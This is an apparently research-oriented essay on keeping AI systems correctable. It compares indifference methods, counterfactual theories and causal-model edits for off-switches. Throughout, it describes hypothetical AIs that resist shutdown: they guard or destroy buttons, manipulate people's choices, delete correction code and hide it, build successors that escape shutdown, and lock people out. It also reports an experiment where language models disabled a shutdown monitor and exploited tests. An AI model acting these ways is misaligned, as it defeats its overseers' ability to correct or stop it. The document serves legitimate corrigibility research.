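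The method still has the drawbacks of conditioning on a rare event. If the robot gives a wristband to a guest who looks old enough and nobody corrects it, the chance that the guest has passed a check is 2/299. A drink is therefore worth about 0.007 points, and any ordinary penalty for serving would have to be smaller than that.

### Subtracting the agent's influence

Armstrong's corrected-probability method takes every case into account, including the ordinary ones. It applies to an agent whose goal depends on what people choose, and so has a probability P for each possible goal. The agent may act in ways that change these probabilities, but the designer then adjusts how much weight each goal gets. Let W be the corrected weight of a goal, which starts out equal to P. After a history h, the correction for an action a has two steps:

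1. Find the shift, which is the expected value of P after the action minus the current weight: shift = E[P(next history) | h, a] − W(h).
2. Subtract the shift from whatever P turns out to be: W(next history) = P(next history) − shift.

The average of W after the action then equals W before it, whichever action the agent chose, although a single observation can still raise or lower W substantially.

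We can treat the wristband robot as having two possible goals for each guest: "serve", which makes a drink worth 1 point, and "refuse", which makes it worth −1. A wristband makes "serve" the goal. If a guest looks too young and the designers again use identification checks to set the starting weight of "serve", that weight is 1/3, the chance that the guest is an adult. If the robot gives the guest a wristband, the wristband has a 298 in 300 chance of staying on, so the shift is 298/300 − 1/3, or 0.66. Subtracting the shift gives "serve" a weight of 1 − 0.66 = 0.34 if the wristband stays on and 0 − 0.66 = −0.66 if the human removes it.

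A negative weight would make the agent work against a goal, so Armstrong limits the weights to between 0 and 1 and requires that they add up to 1 across the goals. Among the sets of weights that keep the right average, he picks the one closest to the result of the simple subtraction, measured by average squared distance. For this guest, "serve" gets a weight of 0 if the human removes the wristband and 100/298, or about 0.336, if it stays on, which keeps the average at 1/3.

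Serving the guest with the wristband is now worth 0.336 − 0.664, or about −0.33, so the robot doesn't serve. The wristband gains the robot nothing and adds 2/300 of a point in expected penalties. The weight of 0.336 is also the true probability that this guest is an adult, given that no human has removed the wristband. In this example, correcting the probabilities leads to the same behaviour as the default policy.

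A simpler version allows weights outside the range 0 to 1. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues give an example in which one action sets the agent's goal to R, while another sets it to either R or a second goal, R′, by a fair coin toss. If the first action is the default and the agent takes the second, the correction adds half of R and subtracts half of R′. If the toss gives R, the agent then maximises 3/2 R − 1/2 R′. This goal is consistent, but if R counted paperclips and R′ counted staples, the agent would have a reason to destroy staples. Limiting the weights to the range avoids this, but the agent then ignores the coin toss.

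### The lottery again

Armstrong tests the correction on a version of the lottery problem. An agent has two possible goals, A and B, each with a probability of 1/2, and a ticket with a one in a million chance of winning. The agent arranges for people to choose A if the ticket wins and B if it loses. If the prize is £1 million and money is equally useful for both goals, the ticket is worth £1. An agent that simply held the probability of A at 1/2 would value the scheme at about £500,000, because people now choose A only if the ticket wins.

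The scheme reduces the expected probability of A from 1/2 to one in a million, so the shift is −0.499999. Subtracting it would give A a weight of 1.499999 after a win and 0.499999 after a loss. The first is too high, so the method uses these weights instead:

| Result | Probability | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket wins | 0.000001 | 1 | 0 |
| Ticket loses | 0.999999 | 0.4999995 | 0.5000005 |

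The average weight of A is still 1/2, and the agent still assigns a win its true probability. It values the ticket at £1 with or without the scheme. Its other bets are accurate too, unlike those of an agent that plans only for a jammed button.

The agent can still gain a little if the prize is useful only for A. Without the scheme, an agent that wins has a 50% chance of having goal A, so the ticket is worth 50p. With the scheme, an agent that wins always has goal A, so the ticket is worth £1. The scheme leaves the average weights unchanged but matches each goal to the circumstances that suit it. However, if the agent loses, it is left with a nearly even mixture of goals when it could have found out which one people wanted.

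Armstrong, Leike and colleagues give a starker example of the same weakness. A coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Each reward still has a probability of 1/2, so there is no shift to correct. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues call a goal "uninfluenceable" if it depends only on facts about the environment, which rules out the swap. The policy counterfactual meets this stricter standard, while the correction guarantees only that the averages stay the same.

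Keeping the averages the same does have a benefit. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable goal never makes a choice that is certain to be worse for every goal it might have. An ordinary agent can make such a choice. Suppose the mother in the grid world would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother loses the agent an extra point whichever career is right. An ordinary agent still asks her, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 point as a doctor, even though asking her is worse for both careers.

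### When the agent's goal differs from the one people chose

The correction also separates what people choose from what the agent pursues. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will press an off-switch, and the AI does something alarming that raises it to 90%. To keep the average weight on shutting down at 1/2, the correction gives shutting down a weight of only 5/9 after a press and leaves 4/9 for normal work. This weight on shutting down falls further if the AI makes a press even more likely. If shutting down and working are each worth 10 by their own standards, shutting down scores 5.6 and working scores 4.4, so the AI shuts down. But if working is worth 15, it scores 6.7, and the AI ignores the button.

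Armstrong acknowledged that an agent could drift away from the goal that people want as these corrections build up. He expected this to discourage the agent from influencing people, since it will usually do better when they share its goal. He also pointed out that if the agent later manipulates people into agreeing with it, this will on average only undo the effect of its earlier manipulation. Even if this is true of the probabilities, people will still have been manipulated twice. He planned to add a penalty for influencing the choice.

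The method also needs a default. Somebody has to specify the starting weights by deciding how likely each goal would have been without the agent's interference. Armstrong prefers to let observations, but not the agent's actions, change these weights, so the designer needs a way to separate their effects.

### Stratified indifference

Armstrong's "stratified indifference" deals with the agent that matches its goals to favourable circumstances. It sorts possible worlds by what people would have chosen if the AI had taken a default action, and judges the AI in each world by that goal, whatever people go on to choose. If the possible goals are u and v, an action a scores

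The expected value of action a is P(u chosen under the default) × E[u | a, in those worlds] + P(v chosen under the default) × E[v | a, in those worlds].

In his example, people are equally likely to choose u or v, and the AI has a ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If the ticket loses, u is 0 and v is 0.5. If it wins, the AI can spend the prize to raise the chosen goal to 1. If the AI leaves people alone, u averages 0.1 in the worlds where they choose u, and v averages 0.55 in the worlds where they choose v, so the overall score is 0.325.

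Now suppose the AI forces people to choose u if it wins and v if it loses. An agent that only ignores changes in the probability of each choice would score this at 0.75, since u is always 1 when people choose u and v is 0.5 when they choose v. The stratified score is only 0.3. In the worlds where people would have chosen v, a winning AI spends the prize on u, so v stays at 0.5. In the worlds where they would have chosen u, the average is still 0.1. The scheme makes the AI worse off, so the AI leaves people alone.

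To calculate the score, the AI has to know which facts its action can affect, and Armstrong uses a causal graph for this. He later developed the idea into the policy counterfactual. The main drawback of both is that if people change their minds because the AI is behaving badly, the AI disregards their new choice because it is an effect of the AI's action. Armstrong could see no easy way to tell when people are legitimately learning from the AI and when it is manipulating them.

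### Would an agent keep the correction?

An agent that can rewrite itself might remove whatever its designers added. Arbital's *Utility indifference* gives the example of a function that suspends the AI when somebody presses a button. If the designers just insert this function into the code, an AI that learns to modify itself will delete it, and may hide that the button no longer works. An adjustment to the agent's goal should be more likely to survive self-modification, but this depends on the kind of adjustment.

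Corrective rewards, such as the term that compensates an indifferent agent for shutting down, are among the weakest. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* applies the same compensation to changes of policy as well as reward. The wristband robot could care only about penalties while at the door, then switch to selling drinks at the bar. Each wristband would earn it 1 point at the bar, but a correction of −1 would cancel that point, so the robot would have no reason to hand out extra wristbands.

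Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that this arrangement isn't stable, because an agent that deleted the correction would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They propose cancelling slightly less than the full amount, so that the agent keeps a small fraction ε of its later reward. In the wristband example, giving a young-looking guest a wristband raises the expected penalty by 1/300 and the chance of selling a drink by 297/300, so the robot starts cheating again once ε exceeds 1/297, or about 0.3%.

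A stratified agent has an incentive to modify itself. It now judges its actions by the goal people would have chosen under the default, but later it will pursue the goal they actually choose. If the two might differ, it can serve its current goal better by reprogramming its future self. Armstrong thought compensation could fix this, but it would bring back the weakness of corrective rewards.

The default-policy, auxiliary-event and corrected-probability methods should do better, because the designer can in principle work out a fixed score for every complete history in advance. An agent that maximises such a score has the usual reason to keep it, since it would do worse by its current score if it later maximised a different one. But the agent has the same reason to keep the score when its designers want to change it, for instance because they chose a bad default. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues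 warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal beforehand. In their example, designers have to define "asking" and "parent", among other things.

An agent that has no incentive to remove a correction may still build a second agent that lacks it. For example, an indifferent AI could set up a helper to carry on its work and then switch itself off when instructed.

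*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses a different kind of counterfactual to try to remove the incentive for self-modification. The agent can actually refuse any change to its goal without penalty. Each action then earns the score the agent predicts it would have had if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts. Suppose an agent can score 10 by walking straight to a target, or 9 by taking a detour to disable its off-switch. The direct route carries a 50% chance of a shutdown request, so if the agent accepts requests, its expected score would originally be only 5. With a bonus of 0.1, taking the direct route and accepting requests scores 10.1, while the detour scores at most 9.1, so the agent goes straight to the target and lets people shut it down if asked.

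The agent receives its whole reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, and its objective doesn't depend on anything that happens later. Rewriting its goal therefore can't increase its reward, and Hudson proves that it has no incentive to do so. Helpers and successors that the agent might create are harder to deal with. Hudson's extension penalises actions that create agents without the same property, but assumes that the designers already know which actions those are.

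Hudson also described the new goal to three language models in a prompt. He gave them programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed a plan to do so. When told only to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73% of the time. With the new goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, although they exploited the tests about as often as before. The experiment tests whether models given this goal will accept a shutdown, but it doesn't test whether they would keep the goal, because they had no opportunity to rewrite it.

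## Nearest worlds and nearest models

Conditioning works only with cases that the AI still considers possible, but people also reason about cases they know did not happen. For example, someone who has just missed a train can say what would have happened if the traffic had been lighter. In the classic philosophical account, such claims are about the world most like ours in which the event went differently.

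### The closest worlds

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed this account in the late 1960s and early 1970s. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone. They ranked other worlds by their similarity to ours, and "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in all the closest worlds where A happens. Stalnaker (1968) asked how anyone can learn about unrealised possibilities when all the evidence comes from the actual world. One possible answer is that the closest world shares most of its facts with ours.

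Adding a detail to the supposition can reverse the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who would have won a race if they had been an Olympic athlete, would have lost if they had been an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, and would have won if the other runners had also been snails. Each addition rules out the worlds that were closest before. So a designer who knows what an AI would do if its off-switch failed can't assume it would do the same if the switch failed during an earthquake.

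As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* explains, Stalnaker thought there is always a single closest world, and Lewis did not. If a fair coin was never tossed, Stalnaker's view implies that either "it would have landed heads if tossed" or "it would have landed tails if tossed" is true. On Lewis's view, both are false if a world where it lands heads and a world where it lands tails are tied for closest.

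Unlike Skyrms's conditional chances, the account doesn't involve probabilities, but an AI can add them using a method philosophers call imaging. It takes each case it considers possible, moves that case's probability to the closest world where the event differs, and averages the results. In the £100 agent's lottery scheme, conditioning on no press throws out nearly all the cases where the ticket loses, while imaging keeps those cases and changes each one just enough to leave the switch unpressed.

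Whether the method solves the lottery problem depends entirely on the ranking. If the smallest change is that the button-pressing device jams, a losing ticket still loses, so the scheme averages £90.10 and isn't worth carrying out. If the smallest change is that the device works and the ticket wins, every losing case becomes a winning one and the scheme scores £1,000,090.

### Which similarities count

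Lewis first proposed using our ordinary sense of overall similarity. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that this gives the wrong answer about what would have happened if President Nixon had pressed a button that launches nuclear missiles. There would have been a nuclear war, but a world in which he presses the button and a short circuit stops the missiles is far more like ours than one that has been through a nuclear war.

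An AI that used overall similarity could make the same mistake about its own effects. Suppose it has built a factory and its designers want to know what the world would have been like without the AI. The most similar such world may be one in which another machine built the same factory. The AI would then conclude that it had made no difference.

In 1979, Lewis replaced overall similarity with a list of priorities, in descending order of importance:

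1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Keep the largest possible region of space and time exactly as it is.
3. Avoid even small, local violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts.

Under these criteria, the closest world in which Nixon presses the button matches ours until shortly before the press. A tiny violation of the laws, perhaps in a few of his neurons, makes him press it, and war then follows by the ordinary laws. Stopping the missiles would take another violation and restore only approximate similarity, which counts for almost nothing. A designer wants roughly the same from "if the off-switch failed", with the same past, one small fault, and normal consequences. In the lottery scheme, the criteria select a world where the device jams, because a jam leaves the world unchanged for longer than a different draw would.

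The list still fails in some cases. Suppose you decline to bet on a coin toss and the coin lands heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had bet on heads. For that to be true, the coin must also land heads in the nearest world where you bet. But the toss happens after that world diverges from ours, and under the list, matching particular facts after that point is unimportant. Lewis admitted that he didn't know what to make of such examples.

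Lewis allows small violations of the laws of nature to keep nearly all of the past the same, while other philosophers prefer to keep the laws and revise the past. If the laws are deterministic, the initial state of the universe fixes everything that follows, so today could differ only if a law were broken or the initial state were different. Gallow's *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022) shows that either choice can mislead an agent that uses counterfactuals to make decisions.

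In one of his examples, bet A pays $10 if no law of nature is ever broken and nothing otherwise. Bet B pays $1 if no law is broken and $11 if one is. An agent that is certain no law is ever broken should take A. But with Lewis's counterfactuals, an agent that is going to take A believes that if it took B instead, a law would be broken and it would get $11. An agent that is going to take B believes that if it took A instead, a law would be broken and it would get nothing. B looks better in both cases, so the agent takes B and gets $1 instead of $10. An agent whose counterfactuals revise the past makes a similar mistake when the bet is on the initial state of the universe.

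Gallow's solution is to hold fixed everything that the choice doesn't causally influence, including the laws and the initial state. This also keeps the coin on heads, since declining a bet doesn't affect the toss. However, Gallow accepts that such counterfactuals presuppose facts about what influences what. His theory of influence also uses a notion of closeness between worlds. The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* objects that this closeness can't be ordinary similarity and that he never properly explains what it is.

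### The juror and the brawl

Armstrong compares four definitions of a counterfactual in *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, using an example borrowed from *Romeo and Juliet*. RM is on trial for killing Tybalt C. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that RM took part in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge tells the jurors that the conviction for the brawl is spent and that they should act as if RM had not been involved. In Armstrong's model, RM is 99.9% likely to have a bad character if he took part in the brawl, and almost certainly guilty if he has a bad character. Without a brawl, the chance of anyone making such a remark would be only 0.1%.

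A juror could obey by intervening to set the brawl to "false", but the juror still remembers the journalist's remark and has to explain it. If nine-tenths of that 0.1% comes from plots to frame RM, the juror becomes 90% confident that there is a plot. Plotters wouldn't need to frame RM if he were guilty, so the juror acquits him, which is certainly not what the judge intended.

This is a fair criticism of intervening and then treating old observations as if they came from the altered world. Pearl's full procedure avoids the problem because it uses the remark only in the abduction step, before changing anything. The juror infers from the remark that RM probably did brawl, sets the brawl to "false" and works out what would have followed. In that altered world the journalist would have had nothing to blurt out, so the juror doesn't have to explain the remark.

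Armstrong also objects that the result depends on the direction of the causal arrows. Suppose RM has a Montague gang tattoo, and every member of that gang took part in the brawl. If membership led to the brawl, the intervention cuts that link. The juror then believes that RM belongs to the gang, that every member brawled and that RM didn't. These beliefs are inconsistent but harmless. If the brawl was an initiation ceremony, the arrow runs from the brawl to membership and the intervention leaves it in place. RM is then not a member, and the juror has to explain the tattoo some other way.

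Armstrong thinks this is a general problem, because most laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time and people can draw many arrows either way. But here the two graphs describe different histories, and a juror could learn which is correct by finding out whether RM joined before or after the brawl. The example shows that the arrow's direction matters a great deal, but not that there is no correct direction.

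Conditioning on there having been no brawl removes no causal arrows, so the juror has to explain both the remark and the tattoo, whichever way the arrows point. Perhaps a mad tattooist is marking people in their sleep, and in a city where that happens, someone other than RM may well have killed Tybalt.

The nearest-world reading drops the assumption that everything the juror saw must still be true. The smallest sensible change is to a world where RM didn't brawl, the journalist said nothing about it and RM has no tattoo. The juror knows this isn't the real world, but it is an ordinary one where plots and mad tattooists are as unlikely as they were before the trial, so the juror can weigh the remaining evidence normally. Armstrong notes that this requires a measure of the distance between worlds, which he left for later.

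### Reasoning like someone who doesn't know

Dropping two observations is easy, but some jurors would have to drop far more. Suppose the juror is an old friend of RM who watched him plan the brawl for days, saw it happen and later received videos of it. A world without the brawl would contradict much of this juror's experience. Armstrong suggests looking for the nearest model instead of the nearest world. The juror should ask how a typical juror, with no inside knowledge, would judge a typical defendant after hearing the permitted evidence.

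He compares the friend to an expert. Most people can easily imagine that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago. A palaeontologist knows that the date was about 66 million years ago and can hardly imagine a different one without changing everything else in their picture of the past. The palaeontologist can still answer a question about the 55-million-year date by reasoning with a layperson's simpler picture.

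The right simpler picture depends on why someone asked the question. If a television presenter gave the date as 55 million years, the expert may only need to imagine that the presenter is reliable, without considering fossils. If the question is about a conspiracy of palaeontologists to hide the true date, the expert has to set aside their personal knowledge that no such conspiracy exists.

The juror's instructions are ambiguous in the same way, as a calculation shows. Suppose 20% of people have a violent temper, and 90% of them would have joined the brawl, compared with 10% of everyone else.

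| How the juror reasons | Chance that RM has a violent temper |
|---|---|
| Accepts that RM brawled | 69% |
| Uses Pearl's three steps to suppose that he didn't | 69% |
| Conditions on no brawl and leaves out the remark | 3% |
| Reasons like a juror who never heard about a brawl | 20% |

Pearl's procedure removes the effects of the brawl but keeps what the brawl revealed about RM, so the conviction still counts against him. Conditioning on no brawl makes him seem much calmer than the average person. The judge presumably wants 20%, because the instruction is meant to give RM the trial he would have had if the journalist had kept quiet. Only the nearest-model reading clearly gives 20%. The nearest-world reading could give almost any of these figures, depending on whether RM still has a temper in the nearest world without the brawl.

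An AI could follow the judge's instruction more faithfully than a person can. It could start a second system that has never heard the remark, give it only the permitted evidence and use its verdict. A human juror who has heard the remark may already be interpreting RM's expression or a witness's hesitation differently because of it.

### Making the AI certain that an event never happened

Another approach is to set the AI's prior probability for an event to zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the strength of the evidence, so no evidence can raise the probability above zero. This might seem a simple way to make an AI reason permanently as if the event had not occurred.

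Suppose an agent assigns zero probability to the assassination of President Kennedy. If it ran his security in Dallas, it would send the guards home. Right after the shooting, it would conclude that the films were fake, the witnesses were deluded and the body belonged to a double, and it would then investigate who had staged the deception.

As the agent investigates, its behaviour gradually returns to normal. It finds no confessions and no fakes, so it comes to believe in a conspiracy so thorough that it expects the next document to support the assassination too. Eventually even the conspiracy becomes less plausible than a miracle, such as Kennedy's head exploding from natural causes just as Lee Harvey Oswald fired and missed.

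Suppose the conspiracy starts with a probability of one in a million and the miracle with one in a million billion, and that each inquiry has a 50% chance of exposing a real conspiracy. After about 30 inquiries that find nothing, the two explanations are equally likely. After 40, the miracle is about a thousand times likelier. If the agent finds no other miracles, it concludes that the miracle was a single, unrepeatable one that left no trace. It then expects almost the same future as someone who knows that Kennedy was shot.

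An AI with a zero prior for having a working off-switch could get around that belief in the same way. It might see a hundred identical machines each stop as soon as somebody pressed a red button. It could never accept that the buttons had caused this, but it would come to expect that it would also stop if somebody pressed its own button, so it could start guarding that button.

The Kennedy agent ends up with a false view of the past and an accurate view of the future. Armstrong's noisy wires and quantum measurements are instead meant to change the future without changing the past.

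### Defining causes from counterfactuals

Philosophers in Lewis's tradition reverse Pearl's order, starting with counterfactuals and using them to define causes. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, take the most prominent definition of one event causing another, which Joseph Halpern developed with Pearl using causal models, and restate it for any system that can evaluate counterfactuals. In their version, A is a cause of B if three conditions hold:

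- A and B both happened.
- There is some true fact C such that, if A had not happened and C had still been true, B would not have happened.
- A contains nothing superfluous, so no weaker claim would also meet the second condition.

Holding the fact C fixed handles cases with a backup cause. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it anyway. But let C be the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If Suzy hadn't thrown and Billy's rock still hadn't hit it, the bottle would have survived, so her throw was a cause. The same argument doesn't make Billy's throw a cause, because it would require holding fixed that Suzy's rock missed, and it didn't miss.

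Halpern and Pass prove that their definition agrees exactly with the original one in causal models, as long as C is built from basic facts joined by "and". They prove a similar result for worlds ranked by closeness, if the ranking respects the equations of a causal model and keeps background conditions fixed unless the supposition changes them. In this second result, C may also include a limited kind of "or". Allowing every kind of "or" would make the definition useless, because anything that happened would count as a cause of anything else that did.

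The new definition also covers cases that the original can't, such as causes that involve beliefs. It can include or exclude backtracking, depending on what C contains. The past stays fixed if C contains all the background conditions. Otherwise, the closest world in which Billy doesn't throw might be one where neither child throws, in which case Billy's throw counts as a cause.

That flexibility comes from taking the ranking as given. In another of their examples, Bob runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by entering a secret 100-digit code. Under the original definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion because some code would have worked. Under the new definition, with C restricted to basic facts, it is a cause only if he enters the right code in the closest world where he stays. This result is more sensible, but applying the definition requires knowing what Bob does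 in that world.

*A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to giving a ranking. It describes each world by a list of facts and a list of causal rules. One world is at least as close to ours as another if it keeps every rule of ours that the other keeps and changes no fact that the other leaves unchanged. A computer can check this directly. This definition also makes Lewis's small violations of law precise, as the smallest changes to the rules that make the supposition true.

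This ranking can provably define an actual cause without interventions, as long as no variable influences itself through a loop. Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle might have survived if she hadn't thrown. In one of the closest worlds where she doesn't throw, a small violation makes Billy's rock miss. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle would still have shattered without it. The definition doesn't require a search for a suitable fact C. Checking a counterfactual in this system is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only a manageable amount of memory but may take impractically long when there are many rules.

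The ranking leaves many pairs of worlds uncompared, which is a drawback for a designer. In the paper's video game example, pressing a certain key makes a character jump, but nobody presses it. One of the closest worlds where a player does press it keeps the rule and changes two facts, the key press and the jump. Another changes only the key press and breaks the rule. Neither is closer than the other, so the player can conclude only that the character *might* have jumped. To conclude that it *would* have jumped, the player has to add that the rule stays in force. By the same reasoning, an AI could conclude only that it might stop if somebody pressed its off-switch, unless its designers specified that the rule "pressing the switch stops the AI" still held.

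Both results still need causal information. Halpern and Pass need a ranking, and Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues build their ranking from causal rules that someone has to specify.

### The missing measure

The obvious objection to using nearest worlds in an AI is that nobody has supplied a measure of similarity that an AI could use. Philosophers have raised the same complaint for decades. The linguist Angelika Kratzer wrote that the similarity theory "stays vague where our intuitions are relatively sharp". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Michael Morreau that no satisfactory measure of overall similarity can exist. Morreau adapts the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, treating each respect in which worlds can be similar as a voter.

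Another philosopher, Lee Bowie, argued that any list of priorities complicated enough to match our judgements could be justified only by those same judgements. This circularity would matter less to a designer, who could fit a measure to people's judgements about everyday cases. But the designer would then rely on the measure in unfamiliar cases, such as a powerful AI whose off-switch has failed, where there are few judgements to check it against.

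It is also difficult to choose which facts the measure should compare. *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* points out that the things we change in our heads often don't correspond to any particular part of the physical world. If we made it rain at yesterday's picnic by replacing a block of clear air with a rain cloud, everyone who saw the cloud appear from nowhere would be alarmed. To ask what would have happened if Mr Smith had won the election, we could change the final count, the ballots or the voters' minds. Changing the count might lead someone to discover an error, and changing the ballots would leave people surprised by their own votes.

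The post suggests making the change in a causal graph of human concepts and then using probabilities to find which physical states match the result. This would replace the problem of measuring similarity with the problem of matching concepts to the world, which is also unsolved.

The measure also creates a problem when an agent uses it to choose actions, because the agent can influence which world is closest. Suppose the measure prefers the world with the fewest changes, and the £100 agent builds ten devices that press its off-switch at different times unless its ticket wins. If the ticket loses, the switch could have stayed unpressed only through ten device failures or one different lottery draw. The closest world without a press is therefore one where the ticket wins, and the lottery scheme works again. Lewis's list may have the same weakness, since its first priority is avoiding widespread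 violations. Conditioning on an independent random event does not give the agent this opportunity.

Lewis thought the vagueness of similarity between worlds was an advantage, because counterfactuals are vague in the same way. This is a reasonable defence of a theory about what people mean, but a program needs a definite ranking of worlds. Another option is to calculate similarity from a causal model, for example by counting the interventions needed to turn one world into another. This gives a definite answer, but it no longer avoids causal models.

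Armstrong replies that the purpose of the question should determine the measure. This seems right, and it makes the task easier, because a designer needs a ranking for only one purpose rather than for every counterfactual. For an off-switch, the purpose is to find out what would happen if the switch failed and nothing else was unusual. The designer would keep the past and the programmers' intentions fixed, change the state of the switch and let the consequences follow. But the AI still has to distinguish the consequences of the switch's state from other facts, so the designer needs at least a small part of a causal model.

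The juror example doesn't need a measure of similarity, because a second system that never hears the remark can serve the purpose by giving the verdict. This works when we can separate the forbidden information from everything else the AI has learned. A remark is easy to leave out, but an AI's knowledge of its off-switch may be mixed with most of what it knows about its designers.

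## Explicit causal models, and whether the alternatives avoid them

The rival approach is to give the AI a causal model and edit it. A designer who wants the AI to plan as if nobody will press its off-switch can find the switch in the model, cut the links from its causes, and set it to "not pressed".

Setting the switch inside a causal model has several advantages over conditioning on a random event. The real switch can work every time, because the exceptional case exists only in the AI's calculations. Setting the switch in the model isn't evidence of anything, so the AI has no reason to suspect saboteurs or simulations. The lottery scheme also fails, because the button-pressing device has no effect on a switch set from outside. The ticket keeps its one in ten million chance, and the £100 agent values the scheme at £90.10.

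An intervention is also defined when conditioning would require dividing by zero. Carey and Everitt's proof that utility indifference produces a controllable agent assumes that, whatever the agent does, people might or might not ask for a shutdown. Their result for causal indifference doesn't need this assumption.

Finally, a causal model makes its assumptions explicit, so anyone who doubts that the AI leaves a variable unaffected can point to the arrow they would add.

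### Planning in an edited world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) presents the most developed design of this kind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or exceeds people at general problem-solving.) The design uses two diagrams. The "learning world" represents the agent's real surroundings, where it acts and records what happens. A machine-learning system uses this record to predict how each action changes the surroundings. The "planning world" uses those predictions to project the future and adds a reward. The agent finds the action that scores best in the planning world, then performs it in the real one.

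An ordinary agent's planning world is as accurate as possible, but in Holtman's approach, designers deliberately make it inaccurate. For an off-switch, they leave the switch's effect out of the planning world. The agent therefore plans as if it would carry on after somebody pressed the switch, so it gains nothing by guarding the switch. In the real world, a separate rule makes the agent do nothing once somebody has pressed the switch. The same rule stops the agent after a fixed time, or if its expected score rises above a threshold, which might mean that it has suddenly become much more powerful.

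Another of Holtman's agents has a terminal through which people can replace its reward function. Suppose the agent can use the next step either to make 10 paperclips or to enter a new reward function that gives it 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points in the step after. An agent with an accurate planning world would enter the new function, and would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman reroutes the arrows so that the planning world scores every future step by the current reward function. Entering a new function then forgoes 10 paperclips for no gain. But the real agent rereads the terminal at every step, so it still adopts whatever people enter.

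Holtman had previously built an agent with exactly the same behaviour by adding a correction term to its reward, as in utility indifference. That design needed dense proofs. The diagram of the new design shows that no path runs from the agent's actions to its reward through the terminal's future signal.

The diagram is also small. It separates the terminal's signal from everything else, which the learned predictions cover, so the designer doesn't have to draw a causal graph of the paperclip factory. The designer also knows where to find the signal, because it arrives at the AI's own input. This removes much of the difficulty of finding a switch among billions of parameters, at least when the edit is to an input signal.

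Holtman argues that even a very intelligent agent has no reason to remove its off-switch. Only the agent in the planning world has the reward, and the switch does nothing there, so no plan scores better for removing it. On this view, the objection that the agent will realise the switch limits its reward and remove it confuses the planning world with the real one. The argument is convincing for a machine that works as specified, but less reassuring if training also shapes the planner according to its real results, because training could then favour plans that take the real switch into account.

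The edit removes only the direct reason to interfere with the switch. An agent might calculate that it could get more paperclips by threatening to kill people unless they help, and that the threat would work better if it first blocked access to the switch. It might also melt down the terminal for scrap metal, so Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a supply of scrap closer. In some of his simulations, the people in the planning world attack the agent because their terminal doesn't work, much as Taylor's programmers turn to bombs when the button sticks.

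### Changing what people want

*Stop button* proposes editing the people instead of the button. The AI considers two versions of the future. In one, people try to press the button whatever the AI has done. In the other, nobody tries. Let B be 1 if the button goes down and the AI shuts down, and 0 otherwise. Let V measure success at the AI's ordinary task, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI maximises

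B (if people try to press) + V (if nobody tries).

With some illustrative numbers, the AI's options might look like this:

| Plan | B if people try | V if nobody tries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and leave the button alone | 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Frighten people into pressing it | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Press the button itself | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Destroy the button | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Frightening people takes effort and doesn't change what they want in either version, so the AI doesn't do it. Destroying the button would protect the AI's work only from people who try to press it, and nobody tries to in the version where the work counts.

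This edit also avoids the problem of the stuck button, because nobody tries to press the button and discovers that it has failed. If the edit covers every other way of stopping the AI, nobody uses bombs either. The random-event method has no obvious equivalent, because a hidden mechanism that holds the button up doesn't keep people from wanting to stop the AI.

The drawback is that the designer has to find and change the variable that represents whether people want to press the button. *Stop button* suggests training one model of physics and another of people, connected only through people's bodies, so that the designer can swap in different people. The replacements still have to behave naturally, or the AI might learn to respond only to strange ways of pressing a button.

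The post also acknowledges several faults. The AI would watch people closely for any sign that they wanted to press the button, so it could press it for them. It would want to keep people alive, possibly in terrible conditions, because dead people can't try to press anything. It would also have no reason to make its helpers stop when it shuts down. If a falling object had a 1% chance of hitting the button, V would drop from 0.80 to about 0.79, and drones that ignored the button would bring V back to 0.80. In one of the post's scenarios, the AI shuts down on request and its drones go on to kill everyone, yet both parts of the score stay high.

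Soares objected in the comments that the AI might not let real people press the button. If they saw it preparing to kill them and rushed to stop it, it might lock the doors, because its goal covers only people whose wishes an intervention has set, and these people would have ordinary reasons for wanting to stop it. The post's author replied that training would prevent this. The training simulations let the AI carry out its current plan, however alarming, then make people want to stop it and penalise it if they can't. The AI would therefore learn to leave the button accessible.

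Soares answered that every training case contains an intervention, whereas the real world contains none. A capable AI might notice the difference, and its training would not determine how it then behaved. The author later accepted that this was a serious problem. The problem would be worse for an AI that took many kinds of instruction, since the number of edited worlds would grow exponentially and most would look nothing like reality.

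### Two planners with a veto

John Wentworth and David Lorell propose an AI with two planners, each using a different intervention. One maximises E[u | do(not pressed)], where u is the normal utility function, and the other maximises E[v | do(pressed)], where v rewards a safe shutdown. Unless both planners agree to an action, the AI takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

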